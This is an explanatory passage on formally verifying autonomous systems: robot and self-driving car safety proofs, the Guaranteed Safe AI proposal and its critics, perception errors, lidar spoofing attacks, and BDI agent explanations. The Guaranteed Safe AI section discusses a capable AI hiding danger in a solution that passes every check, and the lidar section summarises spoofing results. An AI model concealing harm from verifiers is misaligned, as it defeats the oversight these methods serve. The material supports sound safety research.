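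These proofs concern the robot's actual distance from an obstacle, at least in the model, unlike the proofs about what an agent believes. Mitsch and colleagues state that verification cannot show whether the model is realistic, so they add a monitor with the same role as the one for the cruise control. It compares each set of sensor readings with the previous set and checks whether the model could have produced the change. If not, it triggers a safe response such as stopping. If a cyclist is faster than the assumed top speed, the monitor can detect this, but by then the robot may be too close to stop in time.

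### A car that does not cause accidents

A safety proof for a self-driving car has to take blame into account, because the car cannot prevent every collision. On a three-lane motorway, a car in the middle lane may have vehicles on every side, and nothing it does can stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, observe that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is meant to guarantee only that a car will never cause an accident, so the car could still be in one that someone else causes.

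Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to proving safety by driving a long way. People have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. Even a million accident-free hours would be weak evidence that a car matches human drivers. The researchers prove that a car with exactly the human accident rate would drive that long without an accident at least 13.5% of the time.

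The model is based on the duty of care in law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. This is close to the standard of the careful human courier, turned into mathematics. It formalises five rules of common sense:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is poor.
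- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car behind must keep a distance that is safe in the worst case it should reasonably expect. In that case, the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes at some minimum rate. The safe distance is how far the car behind travels before stopping, minus how far the car in front does:

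*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b*ᵣ − *v*𝒻²/2*b*𝒻

(or zero, if this is negative). Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b*ᵣ is the least it will brake afterwards, and *b*𝒻 is the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car has a reaction time of 1 second. It may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then it brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before it starts braking. It is then travelling at 22 m/s and covers another 22²/8 = 60.5 m while it brakes. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

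If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During its reaction time it may do anything within the acceleration limit, but it must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of a safe distance, it cannot hit the car in front while doing this. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so it covers the whole journey.

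Now suppose the front car can brake harder than expected, at 10 m/s². It stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, so the rear car would have needed a gap of 61.5 m. With a gap of only 56.5 m, in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it assumed braking of at most 8 m/s², and the driver behind cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake.

A regulator could require the rear car to assume that the front car can brake harder. In the extreme case, the rear car would assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, and would leave a gap of 81.5 m. Other drivers would keep pulling into a gap that size, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming instant stops would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the figures, because these determine what drivers may reasonably assume about each other.

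The rear car followed the rule fully. Whether it harmed the people in front depends on the default it is compared with. It did harm them if the default is a car that left 61.5 m, but not if the default is a car that left 56.5 m. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety settles this with a standard agreed in advance, much as the law does for human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that if all road users followed the rules and kept within the assumptions, there would be no accidents.

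Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions that apply whatever method the car uses to drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rules for driving along a lane in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, and proves that there are no collisions. Its method also turns the model into Python code while preserving the proof. Engineers can run that code in simulation to measure how well the simulated cars match the model. If they have not yet verified the model, they can use any collision they find to correct it.

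### Guaranteed safe AI

Robots and cars are unusual in that a few equations describe most of what matters about their motion. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending outcome guarantees to AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. The 17 authors include Halpern and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers of dangerous systems to be required to show that those systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants are, and do not think testing alone can show this.

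Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes the effects of anything the AI does. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5. Level 1 is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world. The proofs about BDI agents come close to this because they cover every combination of perceptions, but they establish only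 what the agent believes and does.

Specifications have a similar scale, which runs up to a complete account of everything people might want in any situation. Most existing work is far below that. Engineers routinely write specifications for tasks such as keeping a drone inside a safe region, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing them gets harder as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A BDI agent stores its beliefs in a form that AJPF can look up, whereas a black box does not. Even if the chatbot's beliefs could be read, people would disagree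 about borderline cases of harm.

The world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This bound can shrink fast as *n* grows. With one step per second and a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each, the guaranteed probability for an hour's operation is only 2.7%. Guaranteeing 99% for the hour would require a chance of error per step of about 1 in 358,000, and good grounds for believing that figure.

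Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. That seems right, but a model inside a very capable AI may be one that no person can understand or audit, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They therefore propose giving the verifier a set of things a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. Mitsch and colleagues did the same with obstacles, which could move in any way below their top speed.

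### What the critics say

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, answers the main objections. Many come from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software. Nobody had proved that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program from running. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects.

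On the first point, the post replies that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model can correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. The environment models for BDI agents work on the same principle. On the second point, the post proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system.

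Dickson doubts that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, on the grounds that predicting how dangerous a virus is would mean simulating a whole human body. The post suggests a smaller calculation, which would model each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the pair would let the virus into the cell. If no pair would, the virus cannot infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss other dangers, such as a gene for a poison, which would need their own models. According to the post, the full version is beyond current capabilities.

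A very capable AI could also hide something dangerous in a solution that passes every check. The post suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, and the post allows a looser version that limits how much choice the AI has.

Dickson says that the proposal's advocates mostly claim they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe replies that this description is unfair, because a specification can refer to probabilities of harm. A guarantee might then be that a disaster has less than a one in a million chance of happening, though that figure would still depend on the model that produced it.

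The post recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other fields with well-understood science, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet it also says that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate human psychology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If such systems would be used only for tasks with a provably unique solution, the critic asks how much economically valuable work that would include. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible at all is called "risible".

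That last claim is too strong, since the distance test for ground robots is a useful overapproximation. The question about psychology is much harder to answer. A physicist can measure an obstacle's top speed, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a clever message might persuade someone to do.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the work required for proof was itself a good reason to doubt these plans. Engineers have fully verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, and a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that formal methods could remove exploitable bugs from larger systems. Both took a great deal of skilled labour. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relied on AI to reduce that labour, and reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in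 a year.

By late 2026, AI had gone far beyond that benchmark and was writing computer-checked proofs of hard theorems. But a theorem about the equations of fluid flow, for example, is true of the equations and not necessarily of water. If the equations produce infinite speeds, they no longer describe water at that point, because no real fluid moves infinitely fast.

Proofs that are easy to produce help most with software, where engineers can verify the same program that runs. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof no matter who or what wrote it, so people can accept proofs from an AI they do not trust. There is no equivalent checker for a world model or a definition of harm. Dickson had already argued that the greatest difficulties come before the proof, in modelling and specification. According to the post, AI can help with these difficulties too, by drafting parts of a model and finding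 surprising consequences of a specification, while human experts check the results.

This could help people notice sooner what they left out, such as the option of alerting Bob before steering into the fence. It would not settle whether the car should have alerted him. An AI could also prove the formula for following distance in moments, but someone would still have to find out how hard the car in front can brake.

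## How can a verified system still cause harm?

Suppose engineers prove that a car brakes whenever it detects a pedestrian ahead, but its cameras and image-recognition software miss one pedestrian in 10,000. Over a million encounters, the car will fail to brake about 100 times. None of these failures violates the proved property, because the property only covers pedestrians the car detects.

Engineers have to measure the miss rate, which takes a lot of data when the rate is small. To be 95% confident that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent encounters with no misses.

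### An aircraft that misjudges its heading

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how such errors affect a whole system. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a controller steers according to these estimates.

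Nobody has an exact model of the camera, the light and the weather, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran the network on 11,108 images and sorted its answers into five bands of position and three of heading (left, straight and right). The network chose the correct position band for 62.39% of the images and the correct heading band for 69.99%. They combined these rates with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. They could then use the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's centerline.

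In this model, the controller can respond correctly to its input and still cause a failure. Of the 1,972 images taken with the aircraft pointing right, the network classified 211 as showing it pointing left. If the controller receives this wrong heading while the aircraft is on the centre line, it steers the aircraft right to straighten it. The aircraft was already pointing right, so it exceeds the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the published error rates shows that an aircraft in this position receives an order to turn further right about 9.5% of the time.

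Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, which uses the network's internal values to reject images the network is likely to misjudge. The guard passes 82.1% of images. When it rejects one, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. On the images that pass, accuracy rises to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. The chance of the mistaken right turn falls to about 4.7%, which is still far too high for an airport.

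All these figures assume that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how much this matters by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's accuracy on heading was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 time steps, given at least a 90% chance that it starts on the line and pointing straight:

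| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times the correct figure for bright conditions and little more than half the correct figure for dark ones. Similarly, a system that misses an average of one pedestrian in 10,000 could miss a much higher proportion at night.

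Engineers may not know in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues provide a rule for combining stretches of bright and dark in any order. Suppose the aircraft's probability of failing during each stretch is at most *ε*, and that if it survives, it is always in a condition where the same limit applies to the next stretch. Then its probability of failing at some point during *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. If *ε* is 0.05, the bound for ten stretches is about 40%.

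Another approach is to estimate a limit that the errors are likely to stay within. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method based on past examples. Engineers can then calculate which states the system could reach if its errors stay within that limit. If none of these states is unsafe, they have a high-confidence guarantee that the whole system will stay safe over a set period.

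### Deceiving the sensors

Measured error rates are of little use against an attacker, who can choose when and where perception fails. Many self-driving cars use lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can shine a laser at the sensor to hide a real object or make it detect one that isn't there.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report hiding objects from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h. They attacked from the roadside, starting when the car was more than 100 metres away, and had a success rate of at least 96% until it was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. In a separate test, they attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used set of self-driving software. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into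 a mock car. They ran that test at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities, so they did not demonstrate a crash at full speed.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference, rather than lasers, on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. In one scenario, the attack hid another car in 436 of 500 frames of lidar data. In another, where the angle to the target kept changing, it worked in 167 of 200 frames from within 4 metres.

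These attacks do not change the decision-making program. A verified car would not choose to drive into a vehicle that it believed was there, so the attacker removes that belief. The car stays "innocent" in Fisher and colleagues' sense, and the intent to harm is entirely the attacker's. Criminal lawyers use a similar term, "innocent agent", for a person whom someone else tricks into committing a crime. The guarantee can even help the attacker, because anyone who knows that a car always brakes for a pedestrian can make it brake on a motorway by faking one.

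An attack that often fools a sensor does not necessarily cause crashes as often. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences, and traced how false readings pass through a vehicle's software. A false reading matters only if it survives comparison with other sensors and then changes what the vehicle does. Some errors disappear along the way, but others grow. For example, faking an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar is hard, but if an attacker fakes a moving car further away, the vehicle may brake hard because its software predicts that the car is about to cut in.

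Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the sensor can recognise its own reflections. These features defeat many older attacks, but Sato and colleagues designed one that works against marked pulses. They note that more complex marking would require more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

Cross-checking lidar against a camera or radar is another defence. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), this defence relies on mismatches being rare, but they are common in ordinary driving, for instance when low light degrades the camera image. A car that treats every mismatch as a threat may make an emergency stop unnecessarily.

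### Dangers the agent has no word for

An agent can hold only the beliefs its programmers provided for. The satellite that Dennis and colleagues verified receives four types of information from outside, apart from messages: that it is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and that a plan for reaching a position is available. None of these concerns debris, so the satellite's agent could not believe that debris was about to hit it, even if that were true. The model checker AJPF would confirm that the agent never believes debris is approaching, but this would not be evidence that the satellite was safe from debris.

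The check takes its list of inputs from the satellite's own code, so if nobody thought of debris when writing that code, the check omits it too.

A fatal accident in 2018 shows how a missing concept can lead to harm, although the car was not a verified agent. A test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

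Programmers can reduce the danger by requiring a positive belief before the agent acts, as with the cruise control that accelerates only if it believes that doing so is safe. An unforeseen object may then prevent the belief "safe" even if the agent has no name for it, but only if the component that calculates "safe" reacts to things it cannot identify.

Otherwise, engineers have to discover missing concepts by testing. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) calls the difference between the real world and the models used in design a "reality gap". It cites a study of a robot's field tests in which researchers could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs in a crude simulation. Even a crude simulation may therefore catch many problems, but someone still has to decide what to simulate.

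### From a reading to a belief

Even if the agent has the right concept, the software may apply it at the wrong time. For example, the satellite proofs don't cover the component that turns fuel pressure into a report of a broken thruster.

Suppose the component reports a broken thruster when the pressure falls below 60, and a slow leak leaves the pressure at 61. The agent never receives the report and never switches to the other fuel line, yet every property about how it responds to a broken thruster still holds. If the pressure hovers around 60 instead, the report may repeatedly appear and disappear. The proof covers this case better, because AJPF checks runs in which a report comes and goes.

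NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander to an error of this kind in 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. A review board concluded that the legs had probably jolted these sensors while unfolding high above the ground. The software stored the brief signal as evidence of landing and later shut down the engines about 40 metres up. This was the correct decision given the stored belief that the lander was on the ground.

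Proof can help here, because the rule that turns a reading into a belief is ordinary software. Engineers could prove, for instance, that no single brief signal produces the belief "landed". They can also connect proofs about beliefs to proofs about motion. To show how the two approaches could fit together, Dennis and colleagues based their cruise control on an example that other researchers had already analysed in KeYmaera, the theorem prover for continuous motion. But engineers would need to test real thrusters to find out whether 60 is the right threshold for a broken one.

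### Mistakes in the requirement or the checker

Dennis and colleagues report that the agent leading the satellites never believes it has assigned the same satellite to two positions at once. The formula they print for this is, in simplified notation,

□(B left ⇒ ¬(B middle ∧ B right))

This permits the leader to believe that it has assigned a satellite to both the left and the middle, as long as it does not also believe that it has assigned the satellite to the right. The "and" should be an "or". This may only be a misprint, but if AJPF checked a version with the same error, the result does not support the English sentence.

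*Verifying autonomous systems* contains a similar slip about a rescue rover. In English, the requirement is that if the rover's battery is too low for any of its planned routes, it eventually plans to go to its charger, unless there is no route there. But the printed formula has "the set of routes is not empty" where it should have "the set of routes is empty". A rover with any route would satisfy the formula, even if it never went to recharge.

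One remedy is to have software translate the requirements into logic. Luckcuck recommends FRET, a tool that does this for requirements written in a restricted form of English. Another is to put a deliberate error in the program and see whether the check catches it. If the engineers had altered the leader to assign one satellite to both the left and the middle, it would still have passed under the printed formula, and they would have known to recheck the formula.

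The checking tool can also have faults. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals, which are ranges likely to contain the true probability of failure. These intervals should widen as the required confidence rises, but they did not always do so for one property of the taxiing system, where the probabilities were around one in a million. They suspect that the numerical software inside FACT could not handle such small values. The results are not necessarily wrong, they add, since some of the intervals may just be wider than they need to be.

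To make FACT finish in a reasonable time, they also left out every type of mistake that never occurred in their images. For example, the network never judged an aircraft pointing left to be pointing right in 2,101 images. That is good evidence that the mistake is rare, but is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 700. In the one case where they could run FACT both with and without the omitted mistakes, the results barely differed. Running a second tool on the same problem is a sensible precaution, but it won't catch a wrong assumption given to both tools.

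### Changing the program after the proof

A proof about a program does not automatically apply to an altered version. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how small a harmful alteration can be. In the experiment, a humanoid robot standing in for a human had to choose between two buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. Only a second humanoid robot, the assistant, knew which was which.

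About once a second, the assistant considered doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both of them would end up and scored each result. Let *h* be the human's score and *r* the robot's own, where a score is close to 1 for ending up far from the wrong button and close to 0 for ending up on it. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combined the scores:

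| Version | Total score | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *h* | The robot does nothing | It points to the right button |
| Competitive | *r* | It goes to the right button itself | It goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −*h* | It points to the wrong button | It does nothing |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from the human's loss. It uses the same predictions as the ethical one, including that people will follow its advice. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this problem is inherent in ethical robots, because a robot that can predict people's behavior well enough to help them can also exploit them.

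All three versions choose the option with the highest total score, so a proof that the robot does this would hold for all three. A proof that the robot chooses what is best for the human would fail for the second and third. But someone who alters a robot to cheat people is unlikely to repeat the verification.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could be required to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

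### Verified agents that cause harm together

Two agents can each follow sound rules and still cause a disaster together. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Moments later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

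Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The rules did not make clear enough which source took priority, and checking each source separately would have missed this problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots should follow the automatic system.

The vehicle convoy in *Verifying autonomous systems* raises a similar difficulty. AJPF verified that a vehicle never starts to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed, but that belief doesn't guarantee there is a gap to join. Researchers used the model checker UPPAAL to prove that whenever a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicles already in the convoy have made space. Together, the results show that no vehicle starts to join before there is room. But the simplified agents in the UPPAAL proof do not handle unexpected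 events, such as an agreement that nobody requested.

For the rescue rover, researchers wrote a contract for each component, stating what it assumes and what it guarantees, and proved that the contracts together imply the rover's intended behaviour. The rover's goal-setting agent guarantees that it will make the charger its destination if the rover needs to recharge. This method can reveal a component that relies on something no other component guarantees. But AJPF verified the goal-setting agent only for particular positions on the map, while the contract covers all of them.

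Such proofs also cover only the agents and messages in the model. Dennis and colleagues state that their satellite proofs exclude unknown agents, corrupted messages and malicious agents that send conflicting messages. A vehicle on a public road will constantly meet others whose programs its makers have never seen.

### Which of these problems could a better proof solve?

Further verification helps most when the mistake is in the software or the requirements. Engineers can verify the rules that turn sensor readings into beliefs and prove that the components' contracts are compatible. They can test whether a formula captures a requirement by checking it against programs that should fail it. They can also calculate how perception errors affect the whole system, but only after someone has measured those errors in the conditions where the system will operate.

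Engineers need realistic tests and investigations of accidents and near misses to obtain the measurements and to find concepts that nobody thought to include, because proof cannot supply either. Preventing sensor attacks and unauthorised code changes requires security measures. Engineers can prove that a robot will not run altered software, but the proof assumes that an attacker cannot bypass the hardware that enforces this restriction.

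Monitors can detect some failures during operation, but they need information that the agent does not have. The cruise control's monitor receives the same inputs as the agent. If an attacker hides the car in front, both receive the input "safe" and the monitor does not raise the alarm. A monitor with its own radar might detect the car, though it would also cause some unnecessary braking.

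## How does readable decision logic help explain a decision?

After an accident, investigators want to know whether the system misread the situation or knowingly did something dangerous. A BDI agent can help because it keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in a readable form. If it also writes a log as it runs, investigators can look up its beliefs and goals when it acted, which plan it selected and which plans it passed over.

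### An aircraft turns right

Suppose an unmanned aircraft near an aerodrome turns right and narrowly misses a light aircraft on that side. Its program includes these three plans, written in a simplified version of Gwendolen:

```
1  +approaching : { True }            <- turn(right)
2  +approaching : { B traffic_right } <- climb
3  +turn_due    : { B near_aerodrome } <- turn(left)
```

Plan 1 applies whenever the agent comes to believe that something is approaching head-on, because its guard, "True", always holds. Plan 2 has the same trigger but also requires the agent to believe there is traffic on the right. Plan 3 is for routine turns. When several plans apply, Gwendolen normally selects the one that comes first.

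The radar software reports either "right_clear" or "traffic_right". The log of the near miss could therefore look like either column of this table:

| | False belief | Known danger |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant beliefs | approaching, near_aerodrome, right_clear | approaching, near_aerodrome, traffic_right |
| Plan 1: turn right | Condition met; selected | Condition met; selected |
| Plan 2: climb | Condition not met | Condition met, but comes second |
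| Plan 3: turn left | Not triggered | Not triggered |

In the first case, the agent wrongly believed the right was clear, so investigators should examine the radar. *Verifying autonomous systems* would call this agent "innocent". In the second case, the agent believed there was traffic on the right, had a plan for avoiding it, and turned right anyway. The fault is in the program, because the programmer put plan 1 before plan 2 and gave plan 1 no condition about traffic.

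However, the first log does not show that the program was free of fault. Plan 1 does not check for traffic, so the aircraft would have turned right even if the radar had worked. It turned because something was approaching, and the belief that the right was clear had no effect on the choice. To find out whether the agent knew of the danger, investigators therefore have to look at all its beliefs, not only those that explain the turn. They can then rerun the program with the false belief corrected to see whether it would have acted differently.

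### From a log to an answer

Several researchers have called for robots to have a button that people can press to ask "why did you do that?" *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype for Gwendolen agents. Saving the agent's entire state at every step would slow it down, so the prototype logs only key events, such as a new belief, a guard that was true, the selection of a plan or the start of an action. Software can use these events to reconstruct the agent's state at any point.

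To explain an action, the prototype works backwards through the log. It finds the most recent point at which the agent selected a plan containing that action, then the guard that was true and the event that triggered the plan. For the aircraft, the explanation would be that it turned right because it selected plan 1, which it selected because it had come to believe something was approaching. An agent may switch between several intentions, so each one has a number to keep the search from following the wrong one.

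The answer normally stops at the reason for selecting the plan. A user who wants more can click on a belief to ask where it came from. Programmers also write a dictionary that turns entries such as "state(X)" into phrases such as "the robot is in state X".

Koeman and colleagues tried this on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on the wind and the acceptable risk. The agent's developers thought the explanations would be useful to the expert operators who would fly the aircraft, but the researchers had not yet tested them with operators. The prototype also cannot answer "why didn't you?" questions, so it could not explain why the aircraft near the aerodrome failed to climb.

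In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) let a person and an agent question each other. Each has their own account of the agent's plans, what it perceived and what it did. They compare these accounts step by step until they find where they differ.

In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to collect a sample, and a "human" asks why. The two agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving on. The human says the terrain was safe, but the rover replies that it had perceived unsafe terrain at step 15. In another example, a robot inspects barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. The human thought walls had priority, but the program ranked the two tasks equally.

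Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends and that, if the two sides disagree about what the agent did, some dialogue will reveal the source of the disagreement. The source may be a plan that only one side knows about, a difference over which plan has priority, or a difference in what they think the agent perceived. The proofs assume that both sides apply the agent's rules correctly and forget nothing, which is difficult for a person. Both speakers in the examples were programs, and Dennis and Oren selected these dialogues from many that contained pointless digressions.

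### Why this and not that?

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, argue that agents should explain themselves with concepts people use to explain their own behaviour. These are beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are statements of what someone prefers. In their example, an agent that wants coffee can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, better free coffee from a colleague, Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop.

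*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how software extracts these reasons. The agent's goals form a tree in which each goal branches into the ways of achieving it. To explain an action, the software collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, and the conditions that ruled out other branches. If another branch was available, the software adds that the agent preferred the one it took.

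Suppose the agent fetches its staff card so that it can use the kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

However, people who ask for an explanation often have a particular alternative in mind. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, Winikoff's software gives only the two reasons that distinguish these options: the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

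Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Full explanations could contain well over ten reasons, but the median length of contrastive explanations hardly grew once the full explanations had more than ten.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home. Participants ranked five explanations and preferred the one that gave both the assistant's beliefs (no bicycle was available, but money was) and its valuing, or reason for favouring one option (the bus was faster than walking, and it believed speed mattered most to the user). Including a valuing made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times higher, while including beliefs roughly doubled them. The researchers concluded that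 explanations with only one reason, which some earlier systems gave, are too short.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied when people want an explanation at all. They described up to six kitchen scenes to 33 students and academics. In one, a person asks a robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Participants also rated the usefulness of different explanations out of five:

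| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

For the dishwasher, the key circumstance is that the robot cannot open the door while holding cups. Wang and colleagues then programmed a BDI agent to give such explanations when its next action is likely to surprise someone. For each action, the agent stores a list of the actions people expect next. If the next action is not on the list, the agent explains it and adds it to the list, so it doesn't explain the same thing twice.

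Winikoff's 2026 study compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. After careless and inconsistent responses were removed, 104 participants remained, each of whom had read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Participants given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those given full ones. Their median trust out of five was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 for full explanations.

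Preferences were less consistent. In direct comparisons, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. After the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, for example, the contrastive explanation was just that it had a spatula. This helps someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered whether the pancake was ready.

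Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

### One run, every run

An explanation from a log covers one run, but people also ask questions that no log can answer. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects questions from users of household robots, including "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" and "Do you ever mistakenly misplace things?" The first is about a situation that may never have occurred, so someone would have to try it or simulate it. The second is about every run, so it requires a model checker, which could establish only whether the robot ever knowingly misplaces things.

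In the aircraft example, engineers could have asked the model checker AJPF to verify

□(A turn(right) ⇒ B right_clear)

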